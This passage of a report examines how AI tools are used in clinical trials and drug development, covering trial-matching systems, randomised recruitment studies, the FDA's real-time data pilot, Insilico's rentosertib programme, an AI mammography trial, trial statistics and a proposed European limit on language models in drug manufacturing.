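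The researchers interviewed for *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) want robots to take over their most laborious tasks. Robots already do much of the work that repeats thousands of times, such as dispensing liquids into plates. This lets a small staff run a large operation. At the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, one automation engineer and one microbiologist run a $1 million system that isolates microbes from cattle, Scientific American reports.

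The jobs left to people are often short and irregular, and they are rarely worth automating one by one. A laboratory that opens thousands of identical tubes can buy a machine to open them, but one that opens an unfamiliar bottle once a week will not wait an hour for an agent to work out how to grip the cap. Coding agents could change this if skills learned on one bottle worked on the next, or if laboratories could share those skills. So far, the large time savings have come from repeating a task on the same bench, usually with only small changes.

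## Running a clinical trial: recruitment, records and the FDA's real-time pilot

A company must test a new drug in people before selling it. These trials involve a lot of paperwork, which language models can help with, and treatment that takes a fixed time. The best evidence comes from recruitment, where models compare patients' medical records with a trial's entry rules. In one randomised test, this nearly doubled the number of people who joined a heart-failure trial. In another, at a cancer hospital, emails triggered by older AI models made no clear difference. Officials and companies promise that AI will cut trial times by 40% or 50%, but they have published little evidence for this.

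### Three phases and ten steps

Phase 1 trials give a drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. Phase 2 trials test for signs that it works, usually in a hundred to several hundred patients. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group and normally supply the main evidence for approval. Each phase is typically a separate study, so the company repeats most of the steps below for each one.

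| Step | What a language model can do | What people do or sign | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol (the trial's plan) | Draft entry rules and other text | Choose the design and the endpoint, the outcome that decides whether the drug works | Tests of the text, not of the resulting trials |
| Ethics and regulatory approval | Draft forms and replies | An ethics board and the regulator decide | Company claims |
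| Contracts with hospitals | Draft and compare terms | Both sides negotiate and sign | General company claims about paperwork |
| Screening | Compare records with the entry rules | Staff confirm that each patient qualifies | Randomised tests, with mixed results |
| Consent | Draft plain-language summaries | A clinician explains the trial and the participant signs | Mostly proposals |
| Dosing and visits | Summarise notes | Clinicians treat and examine participants | None for the length of treatment |
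| Data cleaning | Flag missing or contradictory entries | Hospital staff correct the record | General company claims |
| Safety monitoring | Summarise reports of side effects | Doctors judge the cause, and the company reports serious cases | A working data link to the regulator, but no measured saving |
| Analysis | Write code and draft tables | Statisticians fix the method in advance and check the results | General company claims |
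| Submission | Draft and cross-check documents | The company signs and the regulator decides | Company claims |

A model can prepare nearly every document in the table, but people still have to take responsibility for the work. In the United States, the doctor in charge at each hospital signs a statement agreeing to follow the protocol and personally supervise the trial.

Evaluations of model-written trial documents have mostly judged the text. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes AutoTrial, a system that drafts entry rules and explains its reasoning. In tests on more than 70,000 trials, its rules were fluent and clinically accurate. These results do not show whether a trial using the rules would recruit faster or give a clearer answer. According to the review, existing rules are often too strict and poorly justified, so a model that imitates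 them well may copy these faults. Another tool, Trial Pathfinder, instead uses real patients' records to estimate what would happen if a trial relaxed its rules.

Language models can also turn a trial's entry rules into database searches, but they sometimes invent terms or map a rule to the wrong field, according to *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*. Faster drafting shortens a trial only if someone was waiting for the draft. For example, a hospital's lawyers may still take six weeks to review a contract that a model wrote in a minute.

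Recruitment is the most mature use, according to that review, and much of the research concerns it. *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* covers 121 studies. Better recruitment is also needed. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching*, cite research in which 22.7% of cancer trials ended early, 34.5% of them because of recruitment problems, which amounts to about one in 13 of all the cancer trials.

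### How a model compares a record with the entry rules

A protocol lists inclusion criteria, which every participant must meet, and exclusion criteria, which no participant may meet. Suppose a trial excludes anyone who has had chemotherapy in the past six months. A database search can find a coded prescription, but the treatment may be mentioned only in a doctor's letter saying the patient finished it at another hospital in March. Someone has to find that line, recognise the drug as chemotherapy and work out the dates.

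Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, divided the matching of patients to trials into three stages. Their system, TrialGPT, used GPT-4 and started from a written summary of one patient.

First, the model writes search terms based on the summary, and a search engine uses them to shortlist trials. The search looks for both exact words and similar meanings, so a trial for "myocardial infarction" can match a note about a heart attack. TrialGPT caught 90% of the relevant trials while keeping only 5.5% of the collection.

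The model then goes through each shortlisted trial's criteria one at a time. It explains how the patient's summary relates to the criterion and lists the sentences it relied on before choosing a label. For an inclusion criterion, the labels are "included", "not included", "not enough information" and "not applicable". Exclusion criteria have a matching set. The listed sentences let a doctor check an answer without rereading the whole record.

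Finally, TrialGPT combines the labels into a score for each trial. It calculates the share of criteria that the patient meets or fails, and has the model rate the patient's overall eligibility from −100 to 100. It then ranks the trials by these scores.

Three doctors labelled 1,015 patient-criterion pairs. TrialGPT chose the right label 87.3% of the time, while the doctors scored between 88.7% and 90.0%. The comparison slightly favours the doctors because the correct answers came from their own labels and later discussion. But the patients were synthetic, and their short summaries were much tidier than hospital records.

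Because the sampled trials had nearly ten criteria each, an accuracy of 87.3% per criterion leaves many trials with at least one mistake. If errors were independent, TrialGPT would get every label right for about 27% of the trials, compared with 31% to 36% for the doctors. Many of these mistakes would be harmless, since TrialGPT often confused "not excluded" with "not enough information" or "not applicable", and none of those labels rules a patient out.

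Jin and colleagues also looked at the 26 explanations that the doctors judged plainly incorrect. In eight, the model reported that there was too little information when a reader could have inferred the answer. Seven came from overlapping definitions of the labels, and four from gaps in medical knowledge, such as failing to recognise that two names meant the same thing. Newer models should make fewer errors of inference and medical knowledge. Clearer definitions would help with the label errors with any model.

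### From eligible to recommended

A patient may qualify for a trial that her doctor would not suggest, perhaps because it offers little benefit over standard treatment or involves a regimen too harsh for someone in poor health. Fang and colleagues built TrialGPT 2.0 to account for this. Each hospital supplies a list of available trials and a written policy on what to favour, such as treatment trials over purely diagnostic ones. The system sorts the trials into "highly recommended", "possible match" and "low fit", and gives reasons for and against each trial.

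In one test, two clinicians judged 100 past patients against nine cancer trials, each with the system's help for half the patients. The help cut the average time to judge a patient against all nine trials by 55%, from 130 seconds to 58. These times exclude reading about the patient, so the reduction over the whole task was smaller. The clinicians agreed with the reference answers about 94% of the time either way, but with help they made fewer serious mistakes, strongly recommending an unsuitable trial once rather than 14 times.

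The more realistic test ran from February to July 2026 at a University of Illinois tumour board, where specialists discuss difficult cancer cases and use a trial list that is updated weekly. For 27 patients, staff searched for trials in their usual way while TrialGPT 2.0 searched separately. The board considered both lists and chose 54 options. TrialGPT 2.0 alone found 37 of them, the staff alone found nine, and both found the other eight. The number of patients with at least one option rose from 11 to 21.

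The extra options also meant more reading. TrialGPT 2.0 proposed 339 trials, and the board recommended 45. Of the other 294, only 12 were clearly ineligible. Patients could apparently have joined the remaining 282, but the board did not favour them.

For three patients, all the recommended trials came from the staff. In one of these cases, TrialGPT 2.0 ruled out a trial for untreated cancer because the patient had already had chemotherapy. The specialists realised that doctors had given it after mistaking the lung tumour for the spread of a different cancer, so the lung cancer was effectively untreated. In another case, the patient had received a treatment between two others, which the protocol did not allow. The board kept that trial as an option, but the patient could still fail the formal screening, so the model's stricter reading may prove correct.

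Fang and colleagues did not measure how many of these patients joined a trial. Two randomised studies have followed patients beyond the first step of enrolment, which is finding a suitable trial.

### Counting the patients who enrolled

The first took place at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, and appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025. Its tool, RECTIFIER, starts from one trial and looks for patients, whereas TrialGPT starts from one patient and looks for trials. RECTIFIER retrieves the relevant passages of a patient's notes and has a language model judge whether the patient meets each criterion. In an earlier test of 13 criteria, it was 97.9% to 100% accurate, compared with 91.7% to 100% for trained staff, according to *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*.

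The researchers randomly assigned 4,476 patients to screening by RECTIFIER or by staff, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*. Staff briefly reviewed the charts that RECTIFIER had passed. Callers then invited eligible patients to join, without knowing which method had selected them. The percentages in the first row come from HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination*.

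| Outcome | RECTIFIER, then staff | Staff alone |
|---|---|---|
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 | 19 |
| Enrolled, as a share of those eligible | 7.6% | 6.7% |

Enrolment was 1.8 times as high with RECTIFIER. The numbers are small, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 1.05 to 3.2, so the true effect could be slight or very large. About three-quarters of the gain came from finding more eligible patients in the same period. The rest came from a slightly higher enrolment rate among eligible patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In each group, more than 90% of eligible patients did not enrol.

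Ozan Unlu, the study's lead author, says AI could almost halve the time a trial needs to complete enrolment. That follows if screening is what delays recruitment and the hospital has many eligible patients still to find. A trial of a rare disease might run out of them quickly. The heart-failure trial also tested ways of getting patients onto established treatment, which patients may accept more readily than an experimental drug. Unlu and two colleagues hold shares in an AI company, AIwithCare.

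The second study found no clear benefit. Mazor, Farhat and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, followed 20,707 patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute. They used models trained specifically to read imaging reports, not a general language model. When a report suggested that a patient's cancer was growing and that treatment would soon change, the system emailed the patient's doctor a list of trials that matched the tumour's genes.

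Over 17 months, 2.20% of the patients in the email group and 2.03% of the others enrolled in a treatment trial. The difference of 0.18 percentage points has a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.58, so the emails may have raised enrolment by as much as a quarter or lowered it slightly. Most patients never triggered an email, which would dilute any effect, but among the 2,127 whose scans suggested a change of treatment, enrolment was 18.1% with the emails and 18.5% without. An effect as large as Mass General Brigham's is therefore very unlikely.

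The models picked reasonable moments, since doctors agreed in 83% of the survey replies that the patient was about to change treatment or had just done so. The lists of trials were less precise because they relied on genes without checking the other entry rules. For half of the email group, a research assistant reviewed each message before it was sent and held back 23%, often because the patient had uncontrolled brain tumours or no cancer that a scan could measure. This review did not raise enrolment either.

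Yaacov, Levi and Peled (2026), in *From matching to facilitation*, conclude from the Dana-Farber result that matching is no longer the main bottleneck in cancer trials. They build matching tools and recruit patients at a hospital in Jerusalem. They write that a consent discussion takes 60 to 90 minutes, while a clinic appointment lasts 15 to 20. Patients also decline because they fear random assignment, prefer a familiar treatment, or have relatives who are too tired to take them to more appointments. The trial may require extra scans, blood tests and travel. Yaacov and colleagues suggest that AI should prepare patients for the consent discussion, check appointment slots and put together the referral. These are plausible jobs for an agent, but the paper does not test them.

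They do not discuss the heart-failure trial, where better screening did coincide with higher enrolment. The difference in setting likely explains the different results, since a faster search helps most when a team has time to follow it up. At Mass General Brigham, staff had more charts than they could read, and callers were ready to contact every patient who qualified. At Dana-Farber, a busy doctor had to act on an email that arrived two or three days after the scan, and many of the doctors probably already knew the hospital's trials.

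Even the saving in staff time varies. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* describes a randomised comparison on past cancer records. People working with AI were the most accurate, followed by people alone and then AI alone, but AI did not significantly reduce the time spent on each chart. Mendel.ai, which sells such software, funded the study. The task and tool differed from those in the TrialGPT 2.0 test, so the 55% reduction in that test may not carry over to other hospitals.

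### What the FDA receives in its real-time trials

During a trial, hospitals send results to the company running it, which checks and analyses them before reporting to the regulator. On April 28, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would watch two trials more directly. Its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said important data could otherwise take years to reach the agency.

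The first trial, AstraZeneca's TRAVERSE, is a phase 2 study of patients with untreated mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer. The second, Amgen's STREAM-SCLC, is a phase 1b study in small cell lung cancer, and Amgen was still choosing hospitals at the time of the announcement. The FDA said it met with each company to agree on which signals to report and when, and that it had already received and validated signals from the AstraZeneca trial through Paradigm Health, a technology company. Clinical Research News' *FDA Piloting Real-Time Review of Clinical Trial Data From AstraZeneca, Amgen* (2026) reports that both trials use Paradigm Health's Study Conduct platform. In a June press release, Paradigm Health (2026) called itself the initiative's sole technology provider.

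The signals concern safety and endpoints. They are high-level, and the FDA will not collect every patient's data, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026). The agency's announcement does not list the individual signals. For example, a company might agree to report when a certain number of patients have had a serious side effect, or when patients' tumours have shrunk by a set amount.

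AI's role is unclear, even though officials promoted the initiative partly as an AI project. The FDA credits "improvements in AI and data science" with making real-time trials possible, but it does not describe any task that AI performs in either trial or mention language models. A model could plausibly extract side effects from doctors' notes. But sending an agreed measurement from a hospital to a regulator requires shared data formats and a secure connection, neither of which depends on a language model. The validated signals show that the connection works for one trial, but not that it saves time.

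With faster reporting, the FDA might spot safety problems sooner and let companies move to the next phase after a shorter pause. The agency eventually wants "continuous" trials with little or no gap between phases. But someone still has to judge whether early results justify exposing more patients to the drug. Checking the data often also makes it easier to mistake chance for a real effect, so statisticians need to set rules in advance for acting on the results.

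The FDA planned a wider pilot for the summer and took public comments until May 29. It asked which parts of a trial could benefit most from AI, and whether to prioritize uses such as recruitment or safety monitoring. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics responded by asking for clearer aims, specific measures of success and a structure for overseeing the pilot.

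The FDA planned to publish its selection criteria in July and choose the trials in August. It appears not to have announced any chosen trials by early December, though it may have selected some without publicising them. On September 15, it opened applications for a separate pilot to speed up the first trials of a drug in humans (FDA, 2026). Schell wrote in *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup*, a November 3 review of federal initiatives, that it "remains to be demonstrated" whether real-time reporting will meaningfully shorten drug development.

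### The 45% of "dead time"

Makary told reporters that, on average, 45% of the time between a phase 1 trial and an application for approval is "dead time" spent on paperwork and other administration, according to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time*.

If AI eliminated all the dead time, Amdahl's formula would give a speed-up of 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Halving it would give 1/(0.55 + 0.225), or about 1.3.

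Drug development as a whole would speed up less, because it also includes laboratory work before phase 1 and the FDA's review after the application. Makary said the whole process usually takes 10 to 12 years. Suppose it takes 12, with eight of those between phase 1 and the application. Cutting those eight years by 45% would save 3.6 years and make the whole process 1.4 times as fast. Patients would benefit greatly, though the speedup would be well short of what AI has achieved in software.

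Axios gives no source for the 45% figure, and it does not appear in the FDA's announcement, which mentions only a general "hiatus" between phases. Its meaning depends on which trials the average covers and what counts as dead time. Between phases, a company analyses its results, chooses the next dose, manufactures more of the drug and decides whether to keep paying. A model might shorten the analysis and the paperwork, but it would not make the drug for the next phase. Some administration also happens while patients are receiving treatment, and automating that would save labour without bringing the application forward.

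The FDA's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, was more cautious. He told reporters there was an opportunity to cut as much as "20, 30, 40%" of overall trial time, which would make trials between 1.25 and 1.7 times as fast. Real-time reporting alone could achieve only part of this, because it does not shorten patient recruitment or contract negotiations with hospitals.

### Formation Bio's claim and its sales

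Formation Bio, whose investors include OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, buys three or four promising drugs a year, runs their trials and sells the successful ones. Its founder, Ben Liu, argues that trials have long been a bigger obstacle to new medicines than drug discovery (Perrigo, 2026, *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma*). The company claims that AI can save as much as 50% of a trial's time by speeding up work such as recruitment and regulatory filings.

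Formation Bio does not use AI to shorten the treatment period, so its claim of a 50% time saving cannot hold for a trial in which treatment takes more than half the total time. In a two-year trial with six months of preparation, a year of treatment and six months of analysis, saving 50% would mean eliminating both the preparation and the analysis. A trial with a month of treatment and a year of recruitment leaves much more room to save time.

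Formation Bio's results so far are the sales of two drugs, one to Sanofi in a deal worth €545 million and another, in which it held a minority stake, to Eli Lilly for just under $2 billion. These deals suggest that the company chooses drugs well, or that its trials produced results other companies valued. They do not show how long the trials took or how long they would have taken without AI. To support the 50% figure, Formation Bio would need to publish the timelines of all its trials, including those of drugs it failed to sell, alongside the timelines of similar trials at other companies.

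## Why trials take years: an AI-designed drug and an AI breast-screening trial

Better recruitment and faster paperwork do not shorten the time a treatment takes to work or a disease takes to progress. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and had a candidate in 18 months. On the company's schedule, approval would come nine and a half years later. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without help from AI. The first results on how many cancers each method found came out in August 2023, but the results on how many each missed did not come out until January 2026.

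### Eighteen months to a drug candidate

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs until breathing fails, and patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. The two main drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the damage but do not reverse it.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico's software looked for a new target, a protein whose activity a drug could change. The software combined gene data from patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of papers, grants and trial records. The team limited the search to kinases, a class of enzymes that drugs can often block, and favoured those that nobody had tried for this disease. The software ranked TNIK first. To check the method, the team had trained it on older data and tested whether it predicted the targets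 that drug companies later took up. Predicting those choices is easier than predicting what will work in patients.

A second program ran 30 generative models in parallel to propose molecules that would fit a pocket in TNIK. Chemists made and tested the best candidates. The first molecules bound tightly to TNIK but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too quickly, so further rounds of design and testing followed. Most of this software was specialised for biology and chemistry, unlike the general language models that ran the Ginkgo and Liverpool experiments.

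The dates below come mainly from two Insilico posts, *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* and *AI Meets IPF*, and from the plan Proffitt (2026) reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*.

| Stage | Dates | Time each person takes the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Target to drug candidate | 2019 to February 2021 | – |
| First human tests (phases 0 and 1) | From 2021 | Up to 7 days |
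| Phase 2a | Spring 2023 to August 2024 | 12 weeks |
| Phase 3 | September 2026 to December 2029 (planned) | 52 weeks |
| Application and approval | March to September 2030 (planned) | – |

According to Insilico Medicine (2026), reaching a drug candidate usually takes 2.5 to 4 years, so AI may have saved 1 to 2.5 years. The whole programme, from target to planned approval, would take about 11 years instead of 12 to 13.5, which makes it 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that once a company has its candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

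Biology accounts for only part of that time. The treatment periods in the table add up to only about 15 months. Animal safety tests, recruitment, regulatory review and gaps between studies take up the other eight years. The gap between the last patient in phase 2a and the first in phase 3 was 25 months, longer than phase 2a itself. Some of this is the administrative delay that companies hope language models will reduce.

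### A promising result in 71 patients

Phase 2a took place at 22 hospitals in China. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking rentosertib and who was taking a placebo. Seventeen patients received the placebo, and three groups of 18 received 30 milligrams once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day, or 60 milligrams once a day. The main purpose was to test safety. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, which falls as the lungs scar.

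After 12 weeks, patients on 60 milligrams once a day had gained an average of 98.4 millilitres (95% interval 10.9 to 185.9), while those on the placebo had lost 20.3 (−116.1 to 75.6). An increase is unusual in this disease. But by a standard approximation, the difference between the groups was 119 millilitres, with an interval from about −11 to 248. That interval includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance, especially since this dose had the best result of the three tested.

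The safety results were also less clear than the company implied by calling them "manageable". AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that seven of the 18 patients on the 60-milligram dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on the placebo. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. With groups this small, the difference in serious events could be due to chance.

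Only a larger, longer trial can settle these questions. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported that Insilico decided to skip the usual intermediate study, phase 2b, and go straight to phase 3 in China. That leaves the company with little evidence for its choice of dose. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first phase 3 dose on September 9, 2026, so results are about three years away.

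Phase 3 will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients. According to Respiratory Therapy, the main endpoint is the annual rate of decline in forced vital capacity. Insilico expects recruitment to take 26 months at about 50 hospitals, or about one patient per hospital every four months. Recruiting twice as fast would bring approval forward by 13 months. The last patient would still need a year of treatment, the same length as in several other phase 3 trials for lung scarring listed in *Disease Mechanisms and Therapeutic Advances in Idiopathic and Progressive Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

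### Waiting for missed cancers to appear

The Swedish trial tested the AI itself. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, an image-reading program called Transpara scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The trial enrolled women from April 12, 2021, to December 7, 2022.

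| Published | Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Cancers found at screening, first 80,033 women | 6.1 per 1,000 | 5.1 per 1,000 |
| Early 2025 | Cancers found at screening, all women | 6.4 per 1,000 | 5.0 per 1,000 |
| January 2026 | Cancers found between screenings | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| January 2026 | Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

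The first row comes from *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, in which Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) stressed that the main result would need two years of follow-up. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) added the detection results for all the women and reported that AI cut the number of radiologist readings by 44%, with no significant increase in false alarms.

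Detection figures alone cannot show that screening has improved. Some of the extra cancers might have grown too slowly to ever cause harm, and nobody knows on the day of a mammogram which cancers it has missed. The main endpoint was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. These cancers are often aggressive. The researchers had to wait to count them, because a tumour has to grow until a woman notices it or another test finds it.

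Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the rate by 20% or more, and it narrowly did so. It did not establish a reduction, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) states that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%.

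Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have gone unnoticed for at least two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Researchers will need further rounds of screening to tell these apart.

The trial took 57 months from first enrolment to final results. Enrolment took 20 months, and the two-year follow-up of the last women enrolled ended in December 2024. That leaves 13 months for analysis and publication, and better software might save some of that time. (Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives December 2025 as the end of follow-up, which does not fit the enrolment dates.) By the time the results came out, the version of Transpara in the trial was nearly five years old. Any long trial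 of an AI system has this problem, since the product may change several times before anyone knows whether the original worked.

### How many patients, and how many months

Suppose 20% of patients respond to the existing treatment, and a company hopes its new drug will raise this to 30%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive if the drug is no better. The number of patients it needs in each arm is:

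n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference the company wants to detect.

The two arms total 580 patients. At 20 recruits a month, enrolment takes 29 months. If each patient's outcome takes 12 months to measure, the trial lasts 41 months. At 40 recruits a month, it lasts 26.5 months. Even if every patient joined on the first day, it would last 12 months.

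Detecting a small difference requires a very large trial because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. Confirming a 12% reduction in interval cancers at the rates seen in Sweden would take more than 500,000 women in each group, or over a million in all. Sweden invites roughly that many women for screening in a year, according to Healthcare in Europe's *AI enhances breast cancer screening performance*.

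A drug with a large benefit can be tested in a smaller trial. If it raised the response rate from 20% to 60%, the trial would need only about 20 patients per arm, and the company could recruit them in two months. AI that designed much better drugs could therefore shorten trials more than AI that finds patients faster. There is little sign of this yet. Zhavoronkov and his colleagues acknowledge that AI-discovered drugs have failed in phase 2 about as often as other drugs, AJMC reports. Even for a much better drug, a small trial would miss rare harms. A company must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000.

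### Measuring something sooner

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, such as tumour size in place of survival. If the company in the example could judge its drug after three months instead of 12, the trial would take 32 months instead of 41.

Both of the trials above already use surrogates. The drug trial uses forced vital capacity in place of survival and ease of breathing. Kristina Lång, who leads the Swedish trial, told Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". A trial that measured mortality directly would take much longer.

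An early measurement may be misleading. *Pamufetinib (TAS-115) for chronic fibrosing interstitial lung diseases with a progressive phenotype* reports a trial of another drug for lung scarring. Until week 10, the higher dose seemed to protect patients' lungs. By week 26, those patients had lost more lung capacity than the control group, an estimated 158 millilitres compared with 64. A 12-week trial might well have made the drug look useful, and the published rentosertib results cover only 12 weeks.

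The FDA grants ordinary approval on a surrogate it already trusts, as it did for nintedanib and pirfenidone on the basis of lung capacity measured over about a year. For serious diseases, it can also grant accelerated approval on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw approval if that trial fails. The agency approved bevacizumab (Avastin) for breast cancer this way in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth, then revoked that approval in 2011 after later trials found no improvement in survival. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has a similar conditional approval.

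AI could help to find new surrogates. *AI Meets IPF* reports that patients in the rentosertib trial whose blood levels of a collagen protein fell further tended to gain more lung capacity. But to prove that a protein predicts survival, researchers need long trials that measure both, preferably with several different drugs, so the surrogate would save time only in later trials.

### Changing a trial while it runs

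An adaptive design lets researchers change a trial partway through, under rules they set in advance. They might stop the trial early if the drug is clearly working or failing, drop the weaker doses, or recruit more patients if the results vary more than expected. Some designs merge phases 2 and 3, which removes the gap between them.

The time saved depends on how soon outcomes occur. Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested several COVID-19 treatments at once and could add or drop them, enrolled its first patient in March 2020. By June it had shown that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths. Hospitals were full of eligible patients, and the endpoint was death within 28 days.

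Stopping early helps less with a 12-month endpoint. In the example trial, researchers would have outcomes for half the patients after about 26 months, but would already have recruited 530 of the 580. Stopping then would save up to 14 months of waiting but avoid recruiting only 50 patients. It would also be uncommon, because one widely used rule requires such strong evidence at the halfway point that a drug working exactly as well as hoped would pass only about a fifth of the time.

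The rule is strict because, if researchers checked the results five times using the usual 5% threshold each time, a useless drug would have about a 14% chance of appearing to work. Stopping early also tends to exaggerate a drug's benefit and leaves less evidence about its safety. The FDA's 2019 guidance accepts adaptive designs if the company plans the changes in advance, controls the false-positive rate and keeps interim results from the people running the trial. A draft international guideline from 2025 takes a similar position.

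AI can simulate thousands of versions of a trial before it begins and show how often each set of rules would give the wrong answer. Statisticians have long done this with ordinary software, so a language model would mainly save them programming time.

### Predicting each patient's untreated course

Patients with the same disease get worse at very different rates, which makes a drug's effect harder to detect. A model trained on past patients' records can predict how each new patient would do without the drug, and some companies call this prediction a "digital twin". The trial still assigns patients at random to the drug or the control group. The analysis compares the two groups, adjusting for each patient's prediction.

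If the predictions have a correlation of r with the actual outcomes, they explain a share r² of the variation between patients, and they reduce the number of patients the trial needs by about the same share. With a correlation of 0.5, the example trial would need 25% fewer patients, or 435, and last about 34 months instead of 41. With a correlation of 0.3, it would need only 9% fewer patients and finish less than three months sooner.

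Part of this gain is available without AI, because statisticians already adjust for age, disease severity and similar facts. If those give a correlation of 0.4 and the model gives 0.5, the model adds a further 11%, not 25%.

A poor prediction does not normally bias the comparison, because patients are still assigned to the drug at random. The risk is that the company overestimates r, recruits too few patients and misses a real benefit. In 2022 the EMA endorsed a version of this method developed by the company Unlearn for phase 2 and 3 trials that measure a continuous quantity such as lung capacity. The FDA's 2023 guidance also allows companies to adjust for characteristics recorded before treatment starts.

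Using predictions to replace some or all of the control group is much riskier. Patients who join a trial often differ from those in old records, and standard care improves over time. The model would then predict too steep a decline, and the difference would look like an effect of the drug. Regulators have accepted comparisons with patients outside the trial mainly for rare or very serious diseases, where a randomised control group is impractical.

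### Could simulation replace trials?

Simulation has already replaced some experiments. In 2008 the FDA accepted a computer model of type 1 diabetes in place of animal tests of software that controls insulin pumps. It also accepts simulations of how the body absorbs and breaks down drugs in place of some small human studies, such as those that test whether two medicines interfere with each other. Some argue that better models of cells and organs will let simulation replace whole trials, with real patients confirming only a few predictions.

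The diabetes model worked because researchers understood how insulin affects blood sugar and had measured it in many people. A drug with a new mechanism has no such record. Before phase 2a, nobody had blocked TNIK in people with lung scarring, so a model of the effect could draw only on data from cells, animals and other drugs. Companies already use these kinds of evidence to choose drugs for trials, and most of those drugs still fail. A simulation can also leave out effects that its builders do not know about, such as unexpected liver injury.

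A simulation model that correctly forecast the results of many trials before they began would deserve some trust for similar drugs, and regulators might then accept smaller trials. But testing those forecasts requires running the trials, which takes years. Insilico already uses its own software to predict the results of its trials, but it is still recruiting 320 patients.

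## Drug manufacturing and Europe's proposed limit on language models

After a drug succeeds in its trials, the manufacturer has to make every batch the same way and keep records that prove it. Machines already do most of the blending, pressing and filling. Much of the remaining work is writing, checking and signing documents, which would seem to suit language models. But in July 2025, European regulators proposed keeping these models out of any task that directly affects patient safety, product quality or the reliability of records. They have since been reconsidering the proposal, and had apparently not published a final text by early December 2026.

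### From ingredients to a released batch

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) applies to every stage of a batch. For a tablet, the company first writes a specification, which sets limits for the ingredients and the finished product, and a master production record, which is the approved recipe. Staff test each delivery of ingredients to confirm its identity. They then weigh and blend the ingredients, press the tablets and package them, recording the actual weights, times, machine settings and signatures in a copy of the master record. If something departs from the procedure, such as a dryer running five degrees too hot, they report a deviation, and someone has to find the cause and judge whether the tablets are still good.

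A laboratory also tests samples of each batch against the specification. The standard sterility test for injections takes 14 days, so a company that relies on it cannot release a batch sooner, even if a model completes the paperwork quickly.

In the United States, the company's quality unit must review the production records before a batch is released. In the European Union, a Qualified Person, a named professional whose training and duties are set by law, certifies each batch. Companies remain responsible when they outsource the work. HPRA (2026), Ireland's medicines regulator, told Qualified Persons that a company using a contract manufacturer needs a contract and must audit the site. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that buying software doesn't transfer responsibility to the supplier either.

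### Validation

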